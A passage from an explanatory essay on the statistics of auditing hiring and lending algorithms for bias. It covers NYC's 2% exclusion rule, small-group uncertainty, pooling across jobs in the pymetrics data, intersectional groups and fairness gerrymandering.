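| Asian | 8.16% | 7.44% | 15.60% |
| Black | 11.02% | 9.16% | 20.18% |

If the applicant pool resembled the city's population, the auditor could omit both Indigenous groups from every table. The auditor would report an impact ratio for multiracial applicants in the race table, but could omit both multiracial women and multiracial men from the table that combines race with sex.

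Published audits leave out information about some small groups. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, 13 of them distinct. The researchers counted 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. Employers had left out information for a fifth of the ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data, and most of these omissions concerned Indigenous groups.

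Some auditors add their own conditions. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2023), which the drug company Pfizer published, covers tests sold by the software vendor HireVue and combines data from several employers. A group's data from an employer was included only if the group made up at least 2% of that employer's applicants and had at least three members above the pass mark and three below it.

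The second condition can exclude the worst results. If a tool rejected all 100 applicants from a group, nobody in that group would be above the pass mark, so the group would get no ratio. The reason for the condition may be that DCI averages the logarithms of the employers' ratios, and zero has no logarithm. But an auditor could report such cases separately.

DCI also applied its conditions to each employer's data before combining the data. Suppose 15 employers each have 2,000 applicants, 20 of them Native American. Together they have 300 Native American applicants, enough for a useful test, but the group would be excluded at every employer because it is only 1% of each pool.

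DCI's tables list "0" applicants for both Indigenous groups, with a dash for the selection rate. In the results for HireVue's communication test, the table by sex covers 29,447 people and the table by race covers 29,134. Both totals include people whose sex or race is unknown. A reader cannot tell whether the 313 people missing from the race table include Indigenous applicants. If they do, the zeros are hard to reconcile with the city's requirement to disclose the number of applicants and the selection rate for an excluded group.

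### Why a percentage is the wrong cut-off

A selection rate is more reliable when it is based on more people. Group C makes up only 1.5% of the applicants in the running example, so the auditor may omit its ratio, even though the difference between its selection rate and Group A's is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If the pool were a tenth of the size, with 300 of 600 applicants selected from A and 5 of 15 from C, C's impact ratio would be lower, at 0.67 instead of 0.72. But z would be only about 1.3, and luck would produce a gap that large in about one audit in five. The 2% rule treats the two cases the same because C is 1.5% of the pool in both.

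The rule can exclude many people when the dataset is very large. Two per cent of the 3.4 million applicants in the pymetrics data is about 67,000. It can also require ratios based on very few people when the dataset is small. One of the city's worked examples has 168 applicants, including four Pacific Islander men. Because these four make up 2.4% of the pool, the auditor has to publish their impact ratio.

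A minimum number of people would be a better cut-off, but no single number works for every tool. With a group of 30, an audit can detect a very large disparity if the tool selects half of all applicants, but it can't detect any if the tool selects one in ten.

### The case for leaving small groups out

Small groups produce many false alarms. A perfectly fair tool that selects half of all applicants has a 15% chance of giving a group of 15 a ratio below 0.8. An employer that published such a ratio could face bad publicity or a lawsuit even though its tool was fair. Employers might respond by adjusting their tools to even out random variation. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this "fairness overfitting", where correcting disparities that aren't real makes a model less accurate.

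A small group can also distort every other group's result. In the city's example, three of the four Pacific Islander men scored above the median, a rate of 75% that ties with Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100%, and every other group's rate would have been divided by that. The impact ratio for the 16 Hispanic men would then have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold.

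The auditor can address both problems and still include a small group in the results by publishing its figures with a warning and choosing a larger group as the divisor.

Small counts can also expose individuals, and the 2% rule does not protect them because the auditor must still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells audits, recommend abolishing the 2% rule because it excludes groups that the law is meant to protect. Abolishing the rule alone would give readers more ratios based on four or five people, without showing how unreliable they are. The change would work better if auditors also had to show the uncertainty in each ratio, or found a way to collect more data.

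### Combining years and employers

The simplest way to enlarge a group is to use data from a longer period. The EEOC's guidelines recommend doing this when the numbers are too small to be reliable, or looking at results from another employer that has used the same procedure in similar circumstances. New York lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool.

Collecting enough applicants from the smallest groups takes a long time. With 15 applicants a year, group C would need almost 13 years to reach 190. If an employer's applicant pool resembled New York City's population, it would need about 86,000 applicants to include 190 Native Americans, and nearly half a million to include 190 Pacific Islanders. In *Kurtz v. School District of St. Croix Falls* (1993), another failed claim in the Wisconsin digest, seven years of hires for one custodial position were still too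 few to show age discrimination.

Old data may also come from a version of the tool that is no longer in use. If a vendor retrained its model last year, a five-year average mixes the current version with earlier ones. An auditor can test each version separately and combine the results only if they are similar, but in small groups even large differences between versions may go undetected.

Combining data from several employers is faster, but it can hide an employer that uses the tool in an unusual way. Employers may also set different pass marks. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it, and in 62% of the audits they could not identify the job. Combined data is most useful when the auditor also lists each employer's figures, even if most of them cover too few people to test alone.

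### Recruiting extra people for the test

Survey researchers deal with small groups by oversampling, which means including more members of a group than its share of the population would provide. An employer cannot choose who applies, but an auditor could recruit 200 Native American volunteers, have them take the assessment and compare their results with those of volunteers from other groups.

Volunteers may differ from real applicants, in part because they have less reason to try hard. The auditor also has to find people suitably qualified for the job in every group, or the comparison will reflect how the volunteers were recruited. An experiment with volunteers can show how an assessment treats comparable people, but it can't replace the selection rates of real applicants.

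New York allows "test data" of this sort only when there is too little historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit". The wording is odd because significance is a property of a result, and a fair tool may produce no significant gap however much data it processes. The condition also seems to apply to the audit as a whole, so an employer with many applicants but few Native American ones probably could not substitute test data for its own records, though it could apparently add a separate experiment.

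The existing test data is poor. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data. Two of the datasets could not show how the tool treats people. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in the other, every group had the same selection rate.

### Exact tests

The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable in small samples. Fisher's exact test avoids it by counting the possible ways to distribute the selections among the applicants. With the small version of group C, 305 of all 615 applicants were selected, including 5 of the 15 in C. If chance alone decided which 305 were selected, a result at least as unusual for C would occur about 30% of the time. The z-test gives 20%.

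Exact tests prevent false precision, but they do not add information. They also tend to be cautious, so they miss even more real disparities. If a tool selects half of all applicants, it has a 6% chance of rejecting all four members of a group by luck. Even if it rejected all four Pacific Islander men, the disadvantage would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

Ferrara and colleagues propose using a version of the z-test when both the group and everyone else have at least 30 selected and 30 rejected applicants, and a Bayesian method otherwise. The Bayesian method starts from an assumption about the likely selection rates and updates it with the data. By default, the starting assumption is that all rates are equally likely.

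They compared this with a fixed threshold on two standard research datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 20 times. For one small group in a criminal-justice dataset, the fixed threshold flagged unfairness in about half of the splits, while their method never did. The fixed threshold was therefore unstable, but this doesn't show that the group was treated fairly, because a method that rarely has enough evidence to flag a small group will also give consistent answers.

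### Ranges instead of verdicts

An auditor can publish a range of plausible values instead of a pass or fail. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for C's impact ratio, calculated with Wilson's method, which is more reliable than the simplest formula for small groups. The calculation treats A's selection rate as exactly 50%.

| Selected from group C | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
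| 54 of 150 | 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.88 |
| 5 of 15 | 0.67 | 0.30 to 1.17 |

With 150 applicants, the tool almost certainly selects C at a lower rate than A, but the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. With 15, the data are consistent with both severe discrimination against C and a slight preference for it. Publishing only the ratio of 0.67 would overstate what the auditor knows, but omitting C would hide the reason to investigate further.

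Intervals can mislead too. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calculates some of its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing data to see how much the result varies. Bootstrapping works with almost any model or fairness measure, but if a tool rejected all five members of a group, every new sample of that group would contain only rejections. The interval for the group's acceptance rate would then run from 0% to 0%, wrongly suggesting that there is no uncertainty.

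*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns intervals into a score called "significant excess", which counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. For the 150 applicants in C, the gap's interval runs from about 6 to 22 percentage points, so the excess is about 6 points. For the 15 applicants, the interval includes zero, so the excess is zero.

This score separates strong evidence from weak well, but a zero can mean either that the tool is fair or that the group is too small to assess. The paper averages the scores of all groups, so adding several tiny groups to an audit would usually lower the average and make the tool look fairer. An auditor who uses the score should also report how many zeros come from groups that were unlikely to score anything else.

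A more fundamental disagreement is over who should bear the risk when the evidence is inconclusive. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024) present small groups as a moral problem as well as a statistical one. They propose testing whether each group is treated well enough, instead of whether all groups are treated equally.

An ordinary significance test starts from the presumption that the tool is fair, which favours the employer. A regulator could reverse the presumption and require proof that the tool's selection rate for C is above 40%, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. With 15 applicants from C, the tool would have to select at least 10. A fair tool with a 50% selection rate would do that 15% of the time, so most fair tools would fail.

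For the smallest groups, an audit needs to allow "inconclusive" as a result. A regulator could respond to that result without treating the employer as guilty, for example by requiring the employer to collect more data or check the assessment in another way.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

A hierarchical model estimates the selection rates of all the groups together, on the assumption that the true rates vary around a common average. It moves each group's observed rate towards that average. The fewer members a group has, the further its rate moves. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses such a model on health data because separate estimates can exaggerate the differences between small groups.

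In its simplest form the calculation is:

estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × common average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's observed rate, and τ (tau) is the typical difference between a group's true rate and the common average. If s is large compared with τ, the weight w is small and the estimate stays close to the average.

The tool selected five of the 15 applicants in group C, or 33.3%. The common average is 48%, which makes s about 12.9 percentage points. If τ is 5 points, then w = 25 ÷ (25 + 166) = 0.13, and the estimate is 0.13 × 33.3% + 0.87 × 48%, or about 46%. With A's rate still at 50%, C's impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.92. The next table repeats the calculation for the larger version of C and for a τ of 10 points.

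| Selected from group C | Observed ratio | Estimated ratio, τ = 5 points | Estimated ratio, τ = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 54 of 150 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

For the 15 applicants, moving the estimate most of the way to the average is sensible because five selections are weak evidence. The bottom row is more troubling because C's disparity is highly significant there, yet the auditor's choice of τ determines whether the estimated ratio is above or below 0.8. Three groups are too few to estimate τ reliably, so an auditor would need results from many groups, jobs or employers to justify a value.

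*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of borrowing strength across groups and found that all three gave substantially more accurate estimates overall than treating each group separately. *SureMap* (2024) combines several evaluations as well as several groups, which might suit a vendor whose tool many employers use.

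Better overall accuracy does not guarantee a better estimate for every group. The model relies on the assumption that a small group probably resembles the others, but an auditor may be worried about a group because it differs from them. If a screening game is unplayable for blind applicants, moving their estimated selection rate towards everyone else's would hide the problem. Herlihy and colleagues also say that more research is needed on the uncertainty around two of their three types of estimate before people can rely on them in practice.

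A hierarchical estimate is therefore most useful when reported beside the raw numbers. A reader who sees "5 of 15 selected, observed ratio 0.67, estimated ratio 0.92" can tell how much closer to parity the model made the result look.

### Testing many groups at once

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A New York audit that combines seven racial categories with two sexes has 14 groups, so it compares 13 of them with the group that has the highest selection rate. If the tests were independent and the tool were fair, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 49%. The real figure differs because all the comparisons share a reference group, and the auditor chose that group because its rate was the highest.

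The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 13 tests, a p-value must be below about 0.4% to be significant. C's original disparity would still be significant. But for a group of 150 with a true selection rate of 40%, the chance of detecting the gap would fall from about two in three to one in three. Smaller groups, which already had little statistical power, would lose most of it.

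The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and applies a threshold that gets easier to meet further down the list. It aims to keep the average share of flagged results that are false to no more than 5%. Bommasani and colleagues used it because they tested hundreds of positions, each with at least 30 applicants of known race. It reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants.

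Some of the flags that disappeared were probably false alarms, but others may have been real disparities backed by too little evidence. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to law enforcement, because the EEOC may choose to investigate particular employers. An investigator can tolerate some false alarms if they can examine a tool more closely, but a researcher estimating how common discrimination is should correct for them.

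A company could also exploit corrections to weaken the evidence about one group by adding dozens of irrelevant comparisons, each of which would make the threshold harder to meet. Auditors can prevent this by publishing their list of comparisons and their correction method before they see the results.

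## Choosing whether to compare by vendor, by job or by intersection

An auditor who has group labels still has to decide which decisions to count together, and a disparity that is obvious under one choice can be invisible under another. A vendor's tool may screen people for hundreds of jobs, and the auditor can calculate each group's selection rate across all of them or separately for each job. The auditor can also compare women with men and Black applicants with white ones, or treat Black women as a group of their own.

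### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each job gets 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.50 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is 1.00, but B's impact ratio in finance is 0.67, and so is A's in the warehouse. Both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold, and a member of B who wants to work in finance gains nothing from B's advantage in the warehouse.

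Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any job. Suppose the warehouse tool selects 60% of applicants from both groups and the finance tool selects 20% from both. If 150 members of A apply to the warehouse and 50 to finance, the tools select 100 of the 200. If 50 members of B apply to the warehouse and 150 to finance, the tools select only 60 of the 200. B's pooled selection rate is then 30% and A's is 50%, a ratio of 0.6.

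An auditor can combine jobs without letting opposite gaps cancel by adding up each group's shortfall in each job, meaning how many more of its applicants would have advanced at the rate of the most selected group. In the table, B's shortfall is 20 people in finance and A's is 20 in the warehouse, for a total of 40. Gaps that arise by chance would add up too, so the auditor should count only jobs where the gap is statistically significant.

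### What the pymetrics records show

Across the 4.2 million applications that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the vendor pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures that also raised no concern.

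Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because discrimination is assessed job by job under US guidelines. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 met both conditions.

Some of the 136 were probably false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing reduced the count to 82, or 10.6% of the positions tested. About four of those 82 may still be false alarms.

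Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 tested positions showed adverse impact, and those 47 received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. If both groups had been recommended at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that figure is the share of applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one.

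The flagged positions averaged about 490 applications from Black people, compared with at most 166 at the other tested positions. The models for high-volume jobs may have been worse, but a significance test also detects disparities more easily in larger groups, so some positions with fewer applications may have had similar disparities that the test missed.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the pooled and separate results differed roughly as in a warehouse and finance example like the one above. The published figures suggest that pooling diluted disparities more than it cancelled them. If models that disfavoured Black applicants for some jobs had favoured them just as strongly for others, many positions should have shown adverse impact against white applicants, but only four did after the correction. The pooled figures also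 show a gap of 5.8 percentage points between white and Black applicants, which is far too large to be chance with this many applications. The pooled ratio stayed above 0.8 because the worst positions were averaged with hundreds of milder ones.

Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact. Among computer and mathematical jobs, 16.7% of the tested positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, yet the ratio for the whole occupation was 0.81. Only architecture and engineering had an overall ratio below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants, and that result rests on ten or fewer positions for each group.

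The records do not explain the disparities. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and she notes that pymetrics trained its models on each firm's current employees, who may not have been very diverse. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not judge whether an employer could defend a model as job-related.

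US law may not have applied to every position either. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Bana criticised earlier research for including overseas positions, but the same objection applies to this study.

### People whom every employer rejects

A comparison by job treats every application as a separate event. Bommasani and colleagues could also follow individuals from one employer to another, because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID. They wanted to know whether "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, leads every employer to reject the same people.

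Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rates of the positions people applied to. However many applications people had made, more of them were rejected from every position they applied to than this baseline predicted.

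Part of the reason is that different companies shared 42 of the models, so an applicant to two companies that shared a model could receive the same score twice. Pymetrics also stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect a whole job search.

The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models to find out whether some people would fail everywhere. Each of the 939 people with usable results received at least 52 recommendations. But in a simulation of a more realistic job search, people needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

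Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection by every company was no more common than it would be if the decisions were independent. They suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be a feature of centralised screening. But the experimenters designed the fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would tend to get more rejections even from employers that shared no software.

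Whatever the cause, an impact ratio for each position cannot reveal these people. They may belong to every race and both sexes, and a single employer's records don't distinguish them from applicants who were rejected once. Only the vendor, or someone with access to its records, can see the repeated rejections.

### Who remains unseen in the pymetrics data

About 60% of the applicants have no recorded race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for demographic information, so the gaps reflect company policy as well as applicants' reluctance to answer. Another 2.6% of applicants, roughly 86,000 people, belonged to racial categories that each made up less than 2% of the total. Bommasani and colleagues report no position-level results for these groups, only that their pooled impact ratios exceeded 0.8. Pooled ratios concealed the disparities against Black and Asian applicants, so they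 may also conceal disparities against these smaller groups.

The researchers also dropped positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which left at most 883 of the 1,746 positions to test for any one racial group. The minimum applied to the position as a whole, so a job with 29 white applicants and one Black applicant could count as tested, even though a test on one person has almost no power.

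Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate total adverse impact, for two reasons. The first is that more people from the affected groups applied to the flagged positions than the records show. The results very likely do understate the number of people affected, provided that the unlabelled applicants fared about as badly as the labelled ones.

That condition might not hold. Suppose the model recommended 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants for a position, a ratio of 0.70. If another 100 Black applicants had not stated their race and the model had recommended 60 of them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 47.5% and the ratio 0.95. Missing labels can hide a disparity or create the appearance of one, and the published results don't show which happened more often.

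Their other reason is that the excluded positions may contain further cases of adverse impact. Testing them would probably have raised the number of flagged positions above 82, but the 10.6% figure would have fallen if disparities were less common in those positions.

Low statistical power is a stronger reason to expect an undercount. Many of the positions the researchers did test had few Black applicants, so a non-significant result there is weak evidence of fairness. The number of people affected is therefore probably higher than reported, but the share of positions could be higher or lower.

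### The case for pooled figures

New York City's rules allow auditors to pool data across both employers and jobs. In one example from the rule that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, an employer wants to screen résumés for a single job posting. The vendor gives the auditor data from several employers, and the auditor merges it into one set of tables.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection addresses the difference between pooled and position-level ratios in its frequently asked questions, although Bommasani and colleagues write that the city's guidance does not. The department states there that companies sharing an audit need not have used the tool for the same type of position. An auditor may publish separate results for each job, but doesn't have to.

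Some pooling is worth allowing because an employer that has never used a tool has no results of its own, and other employers' data is better evidence than none. The city lets new users rely on that data but requires existing users to contribute their own. Pooling also makes small groups large enough to test. Without it, an employer that wanted to avoid detection could divide one job into many titles with few applicants each.

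These arguments are strongest when the employers use the same model in the same way. Pymetrics had 555 models for its 1,746 positions, so a pooled figure for the vendor mixed the results of hundreds of models. New York's law refers to employers that use the same tool, but its definitions do not make clear whether those 555 models count as one tool or many.

Employers can also use identical scores differently. The civil liberties group NYCLU gives the example of one employer that interviews anyone scoring above five and another that considers only scores of nine or more. New York's audits of such tools use the median score, which may be far from either cut-off.

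An audit that compares the shares of each group scoring above the median can miss a disparity among top scorers, even if the groups' scores differ only slightly. Suppose both groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of the same shape, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Then 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85, so the published audit would suggest that the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if an employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, the rates are about 11.7% and 8.3%, and the ratio is about 0.7, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

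Rishi Bommasani told Smith that vendors should measure adverse impact for each model separately and that employers should ask for the results before buying. Each of the 555 pymetrics models would then have its own result, although the average for a model used for several jobs or cut-offs could still be misleading. An auditor with enough data can report results for each job as well as the total. Otherwise, the pooled figure is still useful if the auditor says how many employers, models and jobs it combines.

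### Black women and the single-axis approach

Comparing applicants by race and by sex separately is another form of pooling, because the figure for women combines white women with Black women. An intersectional group is defined by two or more characteristics together. The term comes from *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* by the legal scholar Crenshaw (1989), who argued that American discrimination law treated each characteristic separately and so took white women as the model for sex discrimination and Black men for race discrimination.

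Her main example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which a federal court in Missouri decided in 1976. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. When it later laid off workers, starting with those who had the least seniority, all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority system prolonged the effects of the earlier discrimination.

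The court considered sex and race separately. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination case against the company. They objected that this would defeat the purpose of their suit, which was about how the company had treated Black women. The court replied that they could not combine the two grounds into a "super-remedy". In 1977, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the seniority claim for a different reason, which was that the Supreme Court had just ruled that federal law protects genuine seniority systems even if they perpetuate past discrimination.

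Crenshaw pointed out that white men who allege "reverse discrimination" also combine race and sex. If they had to prove each claim separately, the employer could answer the race claim by pointing to its white women and the sex claim by pointing to its Black men. She found no case in which a court rejected a white man's claim for this reason. Not all courts followed *DeGraffenreid*. In 1980, a federal appeals court held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* that Title VII protects Black women as a distinct group.

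A separate category can also weaken a claim. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent white women or Black men, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. They had held between 0% and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts over three years. But there were so few Black women that promoting two would have raised their share to the expected level, and the court found the evidence insufficient. She might have done better with figures for all women, who also held few supervisory posts.

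Auditors can publish figures by race, by sex and by both together, as New York requires, so they don't face the choice the courts forced on Moore. But these figures only partly address Crenshaw's argument that Black women's experience is more than the sum of racism and sexism, because a selection rate can show that a tool disfavours Black women without showing how.

### Fairness gerrymandering

A tool can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while rejecting everyone in two of the four combinations. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that selects only Black men and white women. The table shows this example with 400 applicants.

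| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A selection tool can reject every Black woman and every white man and still have impact ratios of 1.00 by race and by sex. Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. It can happen by accident, because adjusting a model until selection rates match by race and by sex doesn't limit how selections are divided among the four combinations of race and sex. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common techniques for making models fairer often satisfy the test for each characteristic while leaving substantial gaps between intersectional groups.

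The pattern is less extreme in the pymetrics data. For each group, the next table gives the number of positions with adverse impact against that group, after correction for multiple testing, and the share of the group's applications that went to those positions.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of tested positions | Share of the group's applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
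| Men | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Black applicants | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Black women | 56 | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 71 | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Asian applicants | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Asian women | 57 | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.2% | 19.5% |

An audit by sex alone would have found almost nothing wrong for women, although 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. The figure for Black men is also high. In the pooled data, pymetrics recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men (53.0% against 52.0%). Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities for men and women in each racial group resemble those for the group as a whole. An audit by race would therefore have detected much of the problem.

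Comparing applicants by race and sex instead of race alone raises the affected share of Black people's applications from 26% to about 39%. Part of this increase comes from the method. Each racial group's rate is an average of its men's and women's rates, so the highest of the eight race-and-sex rates is at least as high as the highest of the four racial rates. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate. When that highest rate is larger, Black women's ratio can fall below 0.8 even if their selection rate is no lower than that of Black applicants overall. The increase therefore does not directly measure how much worse Black women fare.

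### How quickly the groups multiply

The judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and the number of groups does grow fast. The table starts with the seven racial categories and two sexes in New York's audits, then adds three more characteristics, with eight categories assumed for religion.

| Characteristics | Full combinations | All possible groups | Average applicants per full combination, out of 10,000 |
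|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 14 | 23 | 714 |
| Plus age (under 40, or 40 and over) | 28 | 71 | 357 |
| Plus disability (yes or no) | 56 | 215 | 179 |
| Plus religion | 448 | 1,943 | 22 |

The third column also includes groups defined by only some of the characteristics, such as disabled women of any race and age. For race and sex, for example, there are seven racial groups, two sexes and 14 combinations, for a total of 23 groups.

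The averages in the last column overstate the size of the smallest groups. If 10,000 applicants resembled New York City's population, only about 11 would be Native American women. Splitting those 11 women by age and disability would leave some cells empty, and an auditor can't calculate a selection rate for an empty cell, whichever statistical test they use.

Despite the judge's objection, an auditor can still check some combinations by choosing a short list in advance. There should be a reason for including each group, such as evidence that employers have excluded it before or that a tool may work badly for it. Black women at General Motors would have qualified for the first reason. The list will still miss any group that nobody thought of.

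### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues proposed letting an algorithm search for the group with the largest disparity. Their version of the test for selection rates gives each group a score:

score = group's share of applicants × difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate

The tool passes if no group's score exceeds a chosen limit. To look for a violation, the auditor trains a second model to predict the tool's decisions from protected characteristics alone. If race, sex and age together predict the decisions better than a simple guess would, the tool must be treating people with some combination of those characteristics differently, and the second model's rule describes that combination. In the four-cell example, race alone or sex alone predicts only half the decisions correctly, but the two together predict them all.

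A computer can check every one of 56 combinations. The search becomes useful with dozens of characteristics, since even 18 yes-or-no questions produce 262,144 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues tested their method on a dataset about crime in American communities, using 18 protected attributes. Using only simple regression models, they found violations and trained a new model that kept them small while still making useful predictions.

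Their method trains the new model through a game between a "learner" and an "auditor". The learner proposes a model, the auditor finds the group with the worst violation, and the learner revises the model. One version provably reaches an approximate solution in a reasonable number of rounds, if each side can solve its part of the problem. The simpler version used in the experiment has a weaker guarantee but needs less computation per round.

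Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find a violation in every dataset that contains one, even if the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no characteristics. Practical methods often find violations anyway, but an auditor who finds none cannot be certain that none exist.

A bigger problem for small groups is that the score multiplies each disparity by the group's size. In the running example, group C has an impact ratio of 0.72 but makes up only 1.5% of applicants. Its selection rate is 12.25 percentage points below the overall rate, so its score is 0.015 × 0.1225, or about 0.002. Group B's rate is only 2.25 points below the overall rate, but its score is about 0.009 because B is much larger. With a limit of 0.02, the tool could reject all 150 members of C and still pass.

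Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting on the grounds that nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate accurately. The weighting also lets them test many groups at once. The data they need grows with the number of characteristics instead of the number of groups, but only because the method tolerates large errors in the rates of small groups. Subgroup auditing is therefore good at finding large groups that nobody had thought to compare, but poor at protecting the groups that auditors already leave out for being too small.

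The auditor also has to limit which groups the search may consider. Any tool that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the group of everyone it wrongly rejected, but that group exists only because of the search. Restricting the search to groups with a simple description makes it less likely to produce such groups. An auditor can also search one half of the data and test the result on the other half, which avoids mistaking the most extreme of many chance results for discrimination. However, this split makes small groups even smaller.

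Lenders can apply the same idea to their estimates of whether people will repay. A related standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every subgroup the auditor specifies, such as disabled women over 40. Both methods need a label for every characteristic they use, and lenders outside the mortgage market generally have none for race or disability.

The result may also be hard to use in court or explain to the people affected. In their experiment, Kearns and colleagues allowed groups formed by weighting each characteristic and including everyone whose total passes a threshold. A search could find that a tool disfavours people with a certain mix of age, income and ancestry, none of which is decisive alone. The disparity could be real, but the group's members could not recognise one another, and a judge who doubted that Black women were a class would be unlikely to accept this group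 as one.

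## Finding people excluded before the algorithm decides

A bias audit leaves out anyone who never heard about the job or loan, gave up on the form, or had too little on record for the algorithm to score. An organisation can lose most of a group in these ways and still publish a perfect impact ratio.

Suppose 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B are qualified for a job. The advert reaches fewer members of B, and more of them give up partway through the application.

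| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Completed applications | 400 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Selected | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate among applicants | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Selection rate among qualified people | 20% | 4% | 0.20 |

The audit's ratio would be 1.00, although a qualified member of B was only a fifth as likely to be selected. If only B's strongest members persisted and the tool selected 48 of the 80, B's selection rate would be 60%, and A would have the lower ratio.

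### People without a credit score

Most US lenders rely on credit scores, which scoring companies calculate from the records of three national credit bureaus. People with no record are called "credit invisible". Others have a record but no score, because they have too few accounts or no recent activity. Immigrants usually start with no US record, and American lenders generally can't see a foreign credit history.

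The best-known estimates come from the CFPB's *Data Point* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015), which compared the number of adults in each census tract with the number of credit records there. It then used differences in racial make-up and income between tracts to estimate how often people in each racial and income group lacked a credit record or score in 2010.

| Group | No credit record | Record but no score |
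|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 7% |
| Black | 15% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 12% |
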